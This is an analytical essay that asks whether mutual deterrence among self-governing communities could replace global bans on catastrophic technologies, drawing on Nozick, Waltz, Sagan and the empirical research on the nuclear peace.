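# Mutual deterrence among communities as a substitute for global technology restriction

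## The proposal and the debate it borrows from

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker. The nuclear powers have relied on it since the early Cold War, and scholars of international politics still disagree about how well it works and whether it would keep working if many more states had nuclear weapons. Deterrence also offers a possible answer to the older question in political philosophy of how people with very different ideas of the good life can share a world.

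Suppose that the world consists of many communities, which are states or smaller groups that govern themselves on most matters. One may be devoutly religious, another communist, another devoted to free markets. They don't have to agree on how to live, because people who dislike one community can move to another. This works as long as communities can't do each other much harm, so it fails once one of them has a catastrophic capability, meaning a technology or stockpile with which it could kill a large part of the population of others. How a community runs its laboratories and its army then matters to people in every other community.

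One response is a global restriction, a binding rule that forbids or limits the capability in every community, with ways to check compliance and enforce it. The alternative is to let communities hold such capabilities and rely on each one's fear of retaliation from the others.

### Three pluralist orders

The best-known design for a world of many communities comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). Nozick argued that no single society is best for everyone, so people should build a framework within which they can found, join and leave communities of almost any character. Communities within this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. A kibbutz, for example, may insist on equal sharing and refuse to let a member opt out while staying. A central authority would stop communities from invading and seizing others, settle conflicts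 that they cannot settle peacefully, and protect the individual's right to leave. None of these tasks covers a community that arms itself heavily but attacks no one. Nozick also admitted that "imperialistic" utopians, who want to force everyone into one pattern of life, would oppose the framework, and a catastrophic capability would be most worrying in their hands.

An earlier chapter of the book is more relevant to the problem. There Nozick asked when one nation may strike another first. He accepted the usual view that it may do so if the other is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack when ready, but not merely because the other is growing stronger and might attack some day. He argued that the difference depends on whether the harm requires a further decision to do wrong, not on how probable the harm is. If a neighbour were spinning a roulette wheel that would inflict the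 damage of war with probability 0.025, a nation could act in self-defence, because the wheel can do its harm without any further decision. It may not attack a neighbour that is only arming, even if the chance of eventual war is the same, because that neighbour would still have to decide to do wrong. Nozick's principle is that others may prohibit acts that are dangerous in the way the wheel is, but may not prohibit an act just because it makes a later wrong decision more likely.

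Under this principle, a ban on merely possessing catastrophic capabilities would be hard to justify where a community keeps its arsenal under firm control for its own defence. The principle does not protect a laboratory from which a lethal pathogen might escape, because an escape needs no further decision. Nozick considered the objection that those who wait may be too weak to resist by the time the wrong is done, and replied that it is "not absurd" to ask them to wait anyway. He had in mind rival nations and protection agencies, where waiting leaves a party in a worse position. His reply is much harder to accept when those who wait may not survive.

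The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), imagined a similar world. A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to found a colony. Each colony lives by its own charter, under a united government called UniGov, which does more than Nozick's authority but still rather little:

- It bans war between communities, and every community contributes to a common military whose only job is to put down invaders.
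- It stops harms that spill over borders. Alexander's example is carbon emissions that threaten other communities, and the military stands behind this rule too.
- It prevents communities from pushing unwanted media or technology on each other.
- It guarantees free passage out, and has its own representatives teach every child about the other communities and how to reach them.

Alexander's essay never mentions weapons of mass destruction, and UniGov is badly equipped to handle them. Its army must be able to beat any community that breaks the rules. A community with a few hidden warheads could threaten the cities that supply the army, and could then ignore the other rules, including the right of exit. Alexander backs that right with a threat to burn the city of anyone who holds people by force. UniGov would have to keep such weapons out of the communities' hands or give up governing those that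 had them. Its rule on spillovers comes closest to a remedy, because a laboratory leak is a spillover much like smoke from a smokestack. The blogger unifixion accepts in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* that an archipelago may need global bodies for nuclear weapons and AI research, provided that their mandates stay as narrow as possible.

The Mises Institute's *If America Splits Up, What Happens to the Nukes?*, a chapter from a libertarian case for breaking up the United States, argues that some of the successor states could keep nuclear weapons and use them to deter attack. It holds that a state's size hardly matters, since Israel has fewer people than the state of Georgia and an estimated eighty assembled warheads. A state needs only enough warheads to hide or move some of them out of reach of a surprise attack, a number the chapter puts at "well under one hundred".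 States without nuclear weapons could rely on an armed neighbour for protection, as Canada relies on the United States.

The chapter's main precedent is Ukraine, which inherited about a third of the Soviet arsenal when it became independent in 1991. It probably never acquired everything it needed to launch the missiles, though it seems to have had full control of the bombers. In 1994 it began giving up the weapons in return for assurances about its territory, and twenty years later Russia annexed Crimea. For the Mises Institute, that history shows what a small state loses by disarming. It also shows that a nuclear power can break apart without a general war over the warheads. It is poor evidence that a cluster of new states could keep such weapons and live in peace, because Ukraine did not keep them. The argument also concerns only one kind of weapon, held by a few governments. Its answer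 to the worry about terrorists, which follows the political scientist John Mueller, is that no government would hand over a bomb that others might trace back to it, but this applies only to weapons that can be traced.

### What deterrence offers that a ban does not

Deterrence is attractive because it seems not to need the central authority that Nozick and Alexander both relied on. A global restriction requires an enforcer strong enough to search and overpower any community, and such an enforcer is itself dangerous. Nozick acknowledged that controlling such an authority was a difficult and important problem, but said he had nothing special to add to the literature on it. Under mutual deterrence, each community enforces its own safety. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) thought that states already live this way. They coexist in what he called anarchy,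 the absence of a government above them, and each must provide for its own security.

A restriction also requires communities that agree on very little to agree on a list of technologies too dangerous to hold, and to revise it whenever biology or computing advances. A threat of retaliation needs no such list, because communities would retaliate for the harm, whatever technology caused it. A restriction requires inspection too, which means giving outsiders the right to enter laboratories and data centres and to overrule local law. For a community founded in order to be left alone, that may be the hardest requirement to accept.

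Restrictions can also fail. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop their spread, and the Mises Institute cites this record against those efforts. If one community secretly breaks a ban that most others obey, it may end up with the only arsenal.

The drawback is that everyone's survival depends permanently on everyone else's fear. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World*, an article in the journal *International Relations*, rejects fear of nuclear destruction as a permanent basis for international order and looks instead to building trust between armed powers. That objection applies even if deterrence works well. Whether it works at all depends on conditions that can only be described with some specialized terms.

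### The terms

Strategists distinguish two ways of preventing an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, as a fortress or a vaccine does. Waltz kept the word "deterrence" for punishment and called denial "defence". Like Waltz, this report uses "deterrence" alone to mean punishment. Waltz pointed out that a purely deterrent force protects nobody. It lets a defenceless victim threaten to "punish you to an extent that more than cancels your gains". The Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its border with Germany before the Second World War, was an example of denial. It could not strike back, but it was meant to make an attack fail.

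A threat of punishment won't deter an attacker who can destroy the means of punishing in a first strike. A community therefore needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. Waltz added that the force's survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and that the force must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Some attacks target the weapons themselves. A preventive strike is meant to destroy a rival's capability before it is complete, as Israel tried to do when it bombed Iraq's nuclear facility in June 1981. A preemptive strike targets a rival that seems about to attack. Each side is most tempted to preempt when either could disarm the other by surprise, since each must then fear being disarmed if it waits. Nozick's principle allows preemption but rules out a preventive strike on a neighbour that has merely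 been growing stronger.

### When an attack pays

Waltz's phrase about cancelling gains compares two quantities, and a simple inequality makes the comparison exact. Let B be what the attacker expects to gain and C the cost that retaliation would impose on it. Let q be the chance that others identify the attacker, and r the chance that they retaliate once they have done so. The attacker pays C only if both things happen, and the probability of that is q × r. Deterrence therefore holds when

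**B < q × r × C**

Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 10 units and retaliation would inflict a loss of 100. If the attack comes by missile from a known place against a well-armed victim, let q and r both be 0.9. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, about eight times the gain, so the attacker is deterred. If the attack is hard to trace and the victims would hesitate to act on doubtful evidence, let q be 0.1 and r be 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, half the gain, so the attack is worthwhile.

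The retaliation is equally severe in both cases. Greater resolve would not be enough to make deterrence work in the second case, because with q at 0.1, even certain retaliation raises the expected loss only to 10, which equals the gain. With r still at 0.5, the victims would have to more than double the punishment or get better at finding the culprit, raising q above 0.2.

Denial lowers the other side of the inequality, the attacker's expected gain. If defences cut the attack's chance of success to one in ten, its expected gain falls from 10 to 1, and the weak threat in the second case is then enough to deter it. Fear of being attacked raises the expected gain, because a community that expects to be struck tomorrow will count the disaster it avoids by striking today as part of B. This is why vulnerable forces are dangerous even among communities that want nothing from each other.

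All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates. A community that wrongly believes it can stay hidden will act on the wrong value of q, and the threat of retaliation will fail to deter it even if the retaliation is later carried out.

The inequality also explains the optimism about nuclear weapons. If C is 10,000 instead of 100, q × r need only exceed 0.001 to protect against the same gain of 10. Waltz argued, without the algebra, that when a country could lose its cities, small doubts about whether retaliation will come do not make an attack attractive. But while a large C can make up for a small q, it can't make up for a q of zero, because q × r × C is then zero however large C is.

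The condition applies only to acts that someone chooses. When a warhead explodes in a fire or a pathogen escapes through a torn glove, nobody has weighed a gain against a cost, so a higher C would not have changed the outcome. Fear of retaliation can still make owners more careful beforehand. Waltz expected new nuclear states to guard their warheads for this reason, since they would not want to be punished if one went astray. But care does not prevent every accident, and the remaining risk has to be added to the risk of deliberate attack. Nozick drew a similar distinction. He would let others prohibit harms that can occur without a further decision, which are also the harms that threats of punishment deter least effectively.

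### Waltz and Sagan

The case that armed communities would keep the peace draws most of its support from Waltz's 1981 paper, subtitled "More May Be Better". The major powers had not fought a general war since 1945, and Waltz credited this partly to there being only two great powers and partly to nuclear weapons, which made war potentially so destructive that leaders became cautious. He saw no reason why new nuclear states should care less about their own survival than the old ones, and concluded that the slow spread of the weapons was more to be welcomed than feared. His claim was narrower than its reputation, because he had in mind a world of perhaps ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states, reached gradually. He allowed that deterrence might fail among the weaker ones, but wrote that "if such states use nuclear weapons, the world will not end", a reassurance that does not extend to communities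 whose capability is by definition catastrophic.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied in a 1994 article that became the chapter "More Will Be Worse" in his joint book with Waltz, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the following year. The chapter accepts that nuclear war would be irrational but argues that it could still happen. Sagan's reason is that military organizations handle the weapons, and without strong civilian control their routines, biases and narrow interests are likely to produce deliberate or accidental wars that serve no national purpose. Many of the states that might acquire the weapons lack such control. Sagan compared the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, which does not show that others can safely follow. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), called the debate "a completely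 unfair fight", since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a little hard on Waltz, who thought the world could survive a failure among small nuclear powers, but it fairly describes the position of anyone who extends his argument to weapons that could kill most of the people on the other side.

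## How the threat of retaliation prevents attack, and what the nuclear record shows

The case for deterrence rests on an account of how wars begin. Waltz thought that most start with a miscalculation, in which one side expects to win with acceptable losses while the other hopes to avoid defeat. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped for victory, although both believed their forces were evenly matched. In 1941 Japan planned to seize the resources it wanted, defend a limited perimeter and hold out for a year or two until the Americans lost heart and settled, which required several unlikely things to go right. These governments went to war despite doubts about the outcome because a country with conventional weapons can lose a war and still exist afterwards.

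### Uncertain victory and uncertain survival

In a nuclear war, a country risks its survival as well as defeat. A leader who expects to lose somewhere between two cities and ten does not need a better estimate before deciding against the war. A small error about the balance of forces can make a foolish conventional attack look sensible, but an error about nuclear damage would have to be enormous to have the same effect. An attacker also cannot protect its cities by winning on the battlefield, because missiles fly over armies. Waltz quoted the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that victory "is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy".

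Waltz argued that leaders are more careful when war could be disastrous, and he compared two crises as evidence. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854 with little information, vague aims and an expectation of easy victory. Kennedy and Khrushchev, facing nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, moved with great caution. Waltz also thought that nuclear weapons weaken an old motive for conquest, because a country that relies on retaliation doesn't need extra land as a buffer. Defenders usually care more about keeping their territory than attackers care about taking it, which makes a threat to retaliate easier to believe.

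Nuclear states may still fight each other, but Waltz expected them to do so only over small stakes, because the closer an attacker comes to a large gain, the more it risks retaliation.

### Why a few hidden warheads are enough

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, wanted to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Waltz thought such figures absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons at the risk that two would survive and fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

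To disarm even a small nuclear state, an attacker has to know how many warheads it has, where each one is, and that nobody will move or fire them before the strike. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Suppose a community has ten hidden warheads and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one warhead survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Even if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, that probability is nearly 10 percent. Waltz suggested that a small state might deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and let others think it had more.

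This calculation may overstate the safety of hidden forces, because the chances of finding each weapon need not be independent. A spy with the list of hiding places would expose the whole arsenal at once. Waltz believed that deterrence could work even if the weapons' odds of survival were rather poor. In 1979 an analyst writing as Justin Galen estimated that China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and that the Soviet Union had almost certainly located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually all" was not good enough. He could think of no Soviet aim worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and perhaps Moscow.

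Waltz therefore cared less about the size of a deterrent force than about whether it met three requirements: part of it must appear able to survive an attack, it must not have to fire early on a doubtful warning, and it must be safe from accidental or unauthorized use. He expected new nuclear states to meet all three, because warheads are small and easy to move and their owners have every reason to guard them. Sagan disagreed most sharply with the claim about guarding. The requirements can conflict, since a community that scatters its warheads to protect them has to trust more people with them. Waltz thought this was mainly a problem with large arsenals, which small states would neither have nor need.

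Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, observes that optimists and pessimists agree on most of these tests, and adds another, that a rival must not attack before the arsenal is ready. Knopf also asks why optimists don't expect most states to refuse to acquire nuclear weapons if leaders dread nuclear destruction so much. Most states have gone without them. Waltz cited an estimate that more than forty countries could build nuclear weapons, at a time when he counted only seven that had.

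### Leaders who are "sensitive to costs"

The argument requires only that leaders be "sensitive to costs", an idea Waltz borrowed from the strategist Shai Feldman. They need not be wise or even rational in any demanding sense. Waltz's examples were rulers whom Westerners thought too wild to trust with nuclear weapons. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain as soon as British troops seemed likely to arrive. Muammar Qaddafi's Libya exchanged commando raids and air strikes with Egypt in July 1977, but both sides kept the fighting limited. If fear of a conventional defeat could restrain such men, fear of losing their cities should restrain them more.

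The examples work because both rulers had something to protect and expected to go on ruling it. Waltz treated Hitler as the hard case. He thought nuclear weapons would almost surely have deterred Hitler in 1939, but he found it just as easy to believe that in 1945, with defeat certain, Hitler would have fired whatever he had. His first answer was that a ruler facing certain defeat may lose the power to command. Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945, and no one obeyed. Waltz also argued that no country would push a nuclear-armed enemy to the point of decisive defeat. That restraint may keep the peace, but it means nobody can force a nuclear-armed community to surrender, even one that holds its own members by force.

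Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly because states take time to learn caution. Every nuclear state's forces are crude at first, and a gradual spread gives each newcomer time to learn what the weapons can and can't do for it. He rejected actively handing them out because rapid change might be destabilizing.

### Carrying out a threat that has already failed

Suppose a community loses a third of its people in an attack. Its surviving leaders would gain nothing by destroying the attacker's cities and might provoke a second attack, so if they are sensible, they may not retaliate. An attacker who foresees this will put r, the chance of retaliation, close to zero, and then even a very large C may not deter the attack. Strategists call this the problem of credibility.

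Waltz thought the problem looks worse than it is because people consider it from the victim's side. The attacker has to decide first, without knowing whether the survivors will reason so coolly. If it could lose everything by being wrong, the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter it. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, made the point without relying on a theory of rationality. He said that governments behave "very carefully" in the presence of awesome dangers.

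Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can't credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it, but it can raise the risk of a war nobody chooses, for instance by putting troops on alert where a local clash could spread. Each side then has to decide how much of that risk it will bear. This is brinkmanship, and it can protect a defender. Suppose a challenger would gain 10 by taking a province, the defender would lose 50 by giving it up, and nuclear war would cost either of them 1,000. The challenger will press on only while the risk of war stays below about 1 percent (10 in 1,010), but the defender will hold out until it reaches 5 percent (50 in 1,000). If the crisis threatens to push the risk to 2 percent, the challenger should back down first.

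The threat of retaliation works only because the danger of nuclear war is real. If each crisis carried a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war would exceed 50 percent after 35 crises.

That example leaves out armies, but a 2015 model by the game theorist Robert Powell includes them. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) use the model as their guide in *No paradox here?* In Powell's model, a challenger decides how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chances if the fighting stays limited, but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. The defender then chooses whether to respond in a way that raises the risk further.

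The outcome depends on each side's resolve, which Powell defined as the highest risk of all-out nuclear war that it would run to prevail. A strong state with little at stake uses less force as the situation grows more dangerous, and beyond some point does not attack at all. Nuclear weapons may make a weak state with a great deal at stake bolder, because its stronger enemy is afraid to use its full strength and the weak state can make the outcome depend on resolve instead.

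Waltz hoped that nuclear weapons would spare poor countries ruinous conventional arms races. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* casts some doubt on that. Schram assumes that investment in conventional forces affects how long a war lasts, and with it the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. When that risk is taken into account, a state may need larger conventional forces for deterrence.

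A nuclear threat may help a state defend its homeland but not help it take another state's territory. Waltz thought that weak states would find it easier than strong ones to make their threats believable, because they could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war. *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, similarly argues that threats of nuclear punishment are credible in self-defence but not in coercion, where the challenger's own survival is rarely at stake and the consequences for the challenger would be too severe. It tests this claim on more than 200 explicit threats meant to force another state to act.

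If that is right, an arsenal could protect a community's way of life without enabling the community to impose it on others. But Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, object that the debate leaves out strategic selection. States choose when to make a threat and when to resist one, so the threats on record don't fairly represent what nuclear weapons can achieve.

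### Testing the nuclear peace

If the threat of retaliation prevents attack, two nuclear-armed states should rarely fight a large war. Scholars have mostly tested this by comparing pairs of states, year by year. One entry in the data might record whether India and Pakistan fought in 1999, along with the distance between them, their trade and their relative power.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared all pairs of states. Its estimates implied that pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. When only one state had them, both militarized disputes and wars were more likely.

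Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, redid the analysis and found that a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million. Using methods they considered more appropriate and controlling for earlier conflict, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less likely to have low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but no more war. Bell and Miller think this is because states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons. They found less support for the idea that weak states rely on the weapons for protection while provoking stronger states.

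Even if the weapons have an effect, a study may find attack "not significantly less likely" because it has too little data to detect one. Bailo and Goldsmith scored conflict between pairs of states from 1954 to 2010 on a scale of 0 to 6, using the level of hostility and the number of battle deaths.

| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
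| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Nuclear pairs have 25 times the average conflict score of non-nuclear pairs, but this is weak evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous, because most non-nuclear pairs, like Tanzania and Turkey, have almost nothing to fight about. Conflict also varies among the nuclear pairs. Twenty-five of the 44 had none, including Britain and France, while India and Pakistan averaged 3.54.

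The count of wars matters most for Waltz's argument. The usual candidate for a war between two nuclear states is the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. If it was the only one in those 1,115 pair-years, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one war in 44,000 pair-years to one in 200, even if each pair-year is treated as independent.

Even that single conflict may not count as a war. Bailo and Goldsmith cite more than 1,000 deaths, the standard threshold for a war, but the University of Alabama's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* gives a possible toll as low as 352. If the lower figure is right, no pair of nuclear states has fought a war by that standard, and an ordinary regression's estimate of how peaceful such pairs are would tend towards infinity.

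Selection effects would bias comparisons of nuclear and non-nuclear states even with more data. States often seek nuclear weapons because they have dangerous enemies, so a careless comparison makes the weapons appear to cause hostility that came first. States also choose which disputes to start, so where deterrence works best, no crisis occurs and none appears in the data. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, tried to correct for two selection effects in a study of all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that the opponents of nuclear states showed restraint in using violence, although the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States with unfinished weapons programmes were more prone to crises.

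In a cross-national analysis published by the Rising Powers Initiative, a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a bomb and drops sharply once it has one, but not below the risk for states that never sought the bomb. Having the bomb may therefore appear protective largely because it ends a danger that the weapons programme itself created.

Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, found a stronger benefit after accounting for differences between pairs of states that earlier work had grouped together. On average, nuclear states were no more likely than others to start a militarized dispute (a threat, display or use of force). They were also less likely to be involved in one, whether or not the opponent had nuclear weapons.

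In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (2009), Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing but had little effect on how often it fought. Michael Horowitz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, also from 2009, found that new nuclear states behaved differently in disputes from experienced ones, and that the dangers were greater in the early years. Horowitz's result supports Waltz's preference for slow spread, but it also suggests that each new nuclear state brings a risky period.

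Some evidence suggests that a few survivable warheads are enough. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins et al. re-examined a claim that states with larger arsenals win more nuclear crises. Once they calculated the uncertainty correctly, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Having an arsenal able to survive a first strike was most consistently linked with winning, but they call that finding tentative because nuclear crises are so rare.

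The studies are consistent with a moderate deterrent effect but do not support an enormous one. Knopf doubts that the historical record alone could settle the debate unless several nuclear wars occurred. He also warns against basing policy directly on the better theory. A theory that correctly predicts peace in nineteen of twenty rivalries may be better than its competitors, but a policy that relies on it could be disastrous if the twentieth ends in nuclear war.

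### India and Pakistan

The rivalry between India and Pakistan has become the main test of how nuclear weapons affect smaller conflicts. In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a more stable nuclear balance makes the balance at lower levels of violence less stable, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that a border war will stay conventional, they lose one reason to avoid it. Robert Jervis, another deterrence theorist, doubted that nuclear stability would lead to more fighting, since an attacker could never be sure of keeping a conventional war under control.

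Trager (2024) gives the paradox a formal basis in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. In Trager's model, conventional war becomes far less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This is awkward for Waltz, because the secure forces he recommended would remove some of the danger that discourages smaller wars.

Scholars usually date Pakistan's nuclear capability to 1990. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The following year Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought to retake the heights but did not cross the line itself.

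Powell's explanation differs from Snyder's, although scholars use the same label for both. Snyder expected war where escalation seemed unlikely. In Powell's account, escalation seemed likely enough to stop India from using its larger army, so Pakistan, which was weaker but cared more about Kashmir, could act.

The participants' statements do not clearly show which account is right. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur quotes V.P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, who said that India held back because its leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly, a specialist on South Asia, finds this implausible for a government that faced an angry public and an election, and credits Pakistan's arsenal instead. Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to choose between the two explanations on the available evidence. Scholars also attribute the Kashmir insurgency to Pakistan's nuclear confidence,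 but Bailo and Goldsmith date its start to 1987, three years before the usual date for Pakistan's bomb.

They therefore tried to estimate how much conflict India and Pakistan would have had if the two countries had not both acquired nuclear weapons. No other pair is similar enough for comparison, so they built an artificial one from a weighted average of several rivalries, choosing the weights so that its level of conflict before 1990 matched that of India and Pakistan. Egypt and Israel make up about 57 percent of it, Greece and Turkey 32 percent, and Nicaragua and Costa Rica most of the rest. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan jumped, while the artificial pair's level of conflict changed little.

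The wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more people than Kargil did but have lower scores, because the scale treats all conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths alike and the five-year averages include the quiet years before the earlier wars. The jump therefore does not show a rise in deaths. A defender of Waltz could say that wars between India and Pakistan became smaller but more frequent, which is roughly what his argument allows.

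The same method showed no increase in conflict in two other rivalries. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the estimate after India acquired a nuclear capability in 1988, perhaps because neither side cared much about the disputed border by then. North Korea is a weak state with much at stake, so Powell's model implies that nuclear weapons should have made it bolder. Bailo and Goldsmith found less conflict between it and the United States after 2006 than they estimated for a non-nuclear pair, though they had only four years of data. The paradox therefore fits one of their three cases, and scholars had chosen to study that case because it seemed to fit.

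A measure of direct clashes may also miss indirect conflict, such as Pakistan's support for militants in Kashmir. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it.

In May 2025 India, the stronger side, also tested the limits of deterrence. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Both sides then used drones and missiles, some against air bases, until a ceasefire on 10 May. The two countries again avoided all-out war, as deterrence theory predicts. But India, which had stayed on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, had now struck deep inside a nuclear-armed neighbour.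 Knopf describes the optimists as expecting nuclear states to be wary of any direct clash, and that expectation looks too strong.

Waltz foresaw part of the difficulty in 1981, when he wrote that "where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run." He had Israel's occupied territories in mind. A threat to destroy an enemy's cities is easier to believe when the enemy marches on the defender's capital than when it occupies a contested ridge. Kashmir is contested in this way, so by Waltz's theory nuclear weapons should protect Lahore and Delhi much better than they protect the heights above Kargil.

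### What a community would have to copy

Waltz wrote about states, so he could assume they had territory. An attack across an accepted border shows that the defender's vital interests are at stake, and the defender can retaliate against the attacker's territory. Communities that people start, join and leave may not have accepted borders. If two of them share a city, neither can bomb the other without killing its own members. Many may also have disputes over new borders, like the one between India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

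A community would also need to hide its weapons, and one that occupies a single valley has few places to do so, although the Mises Institute thought that a state's size hardly matters. Waltz suggested that a small state could deliver its bombs by truck or small boat, which would help it retaliate if the bombs survived the first strike. The right of exit makes the weapons harder to keep hidden, because a technician who leaves for another community may take knowledge of the hiding places along.

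Finally, its leaders must have something to lose that others can reach. Waltz pointed out that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities and more than a quarter of Syria's in three, and argued that rulers want a country they can continue to rule. A movement with followers scattered across many communities has no cities of its own, and a sect that welcomes martyrdom may not count its members' deaths as a loss. In both cases the attacker estimates C as small, however much the retaliation destroys.

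## Accidents, false alarms and unauthorized use

Even leaders with much to lose can end up in a nuclear war they never chose. A warhead may explode in a crash or a fire, or an officer may launch one without permission. A government may also believe a false warning and retaliate for an attack that has not happened, which analysts call inadvertent war.

The deterrence condition covers only acts that someone chooses, so it doesn't apply to the crash. The officer chooses to act, but may care more about revenge or a cause than about the harm retaliation would do to the community. Inadvertent war is the most troubling case for the theory, because even a sensible leader who badly wants the country to survive can start one. Someone who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air expects to suffer the damage C whatever they do, so fear of it no longer deters them. They only have to decide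 whether to fire before the incoming missiles destroy their own. A firm policy of retaliation, which discourages deliberate attack, then makes it more likely that a radar fault will lead to war.

### Sagan's argument from organization theory

Sagan disputed Waltz's expectation that owners would guard their weapons carefully, arguing that a state is not a single owner. Its leaders depend on large organizations, whose limits remain even when the leaders intend to act rationally.

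Organization theorists call one such limit bounded rationality. Nobody in a large organization can work out every consequence of every action, so its members follow standard procedures, settle for the first option that seems good enough, and look for problems where they have found them before. They may also come to treat a narrow goal, such as having a certain number of bombers ready to fly, as the purpose of the whole force.

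Fixed routines can make a force that looks secure vulnerable. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser publicly described Israel's fear of them as a deterrent. Egyptian crews flew patrols and stood ready at dawn, when they expected an attack, and stopped at 7:30 each morning. The Israelis had noticed this and struck at 7:45, while the pilots were having breakfast. In the early 1970s the Soviet navy left many messages to its missile submarine base unencrypted because they travelled through an undersea cable in waters it thought safe. It also put up a beach sign telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. An American submarine found and tapped the cable, and the US Navy could then follow the Soviet submarines on patrol. These cases suggest that people who hide warheads may give them away through habit, although Waltz had argued that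 even a small state could easily hide a few.

Armed forces also have conflicting goals. The missile submarine became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal, yet senior naval officers had been reluctant to pay for it at the expense of their traditional programmes. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the air force's weapons, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. Civilian officials and advisers had to push through both the submarine and the intercontinental missile.

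That remedy requires civilians who can overrule the military, and Sagan argued that many new nuclear states lack them. Officers who run a government turn their attention to domestic politics. Civilian rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty instead of competence. Sagan also thought officers without civilian control would be more likely than civilians to favour preventive war.

Iraq is an example of how such a state may handle its most dangerous weapons. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, Saddam Hussein feared that an attack on Baghdad would kill the leadership before it could give orders, so he gave senior officers of his Special Security Organization advance authority over 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that nuclear weapons had hit Baghdad, and they might have taken a break in communications as evidence.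 In January 1991 American bombs set off an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the blast was so large that both the Soviets and the Israelis asked Washington whether it was nuclear, which an Iraqi officer without communications could not have done.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another so quickly, and in so fixed an order, that people have little time to stop a failure from spreading. A large nuclear arsenal has both features, because its sensors, communications and weapons interact across continents and its owners design it to respond within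 minutes.

Sagan illustrated the theory with the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar went silent, commanders at home could not tell whether a link had failed or a Soviet attack had begun. They therefore installed sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling overhead to check. If the B-52 had crashed on the base and its bombs had gone off, every safeguard would have falsely confirmed an attack, because the radar would have gone silent, the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew would not have answered.

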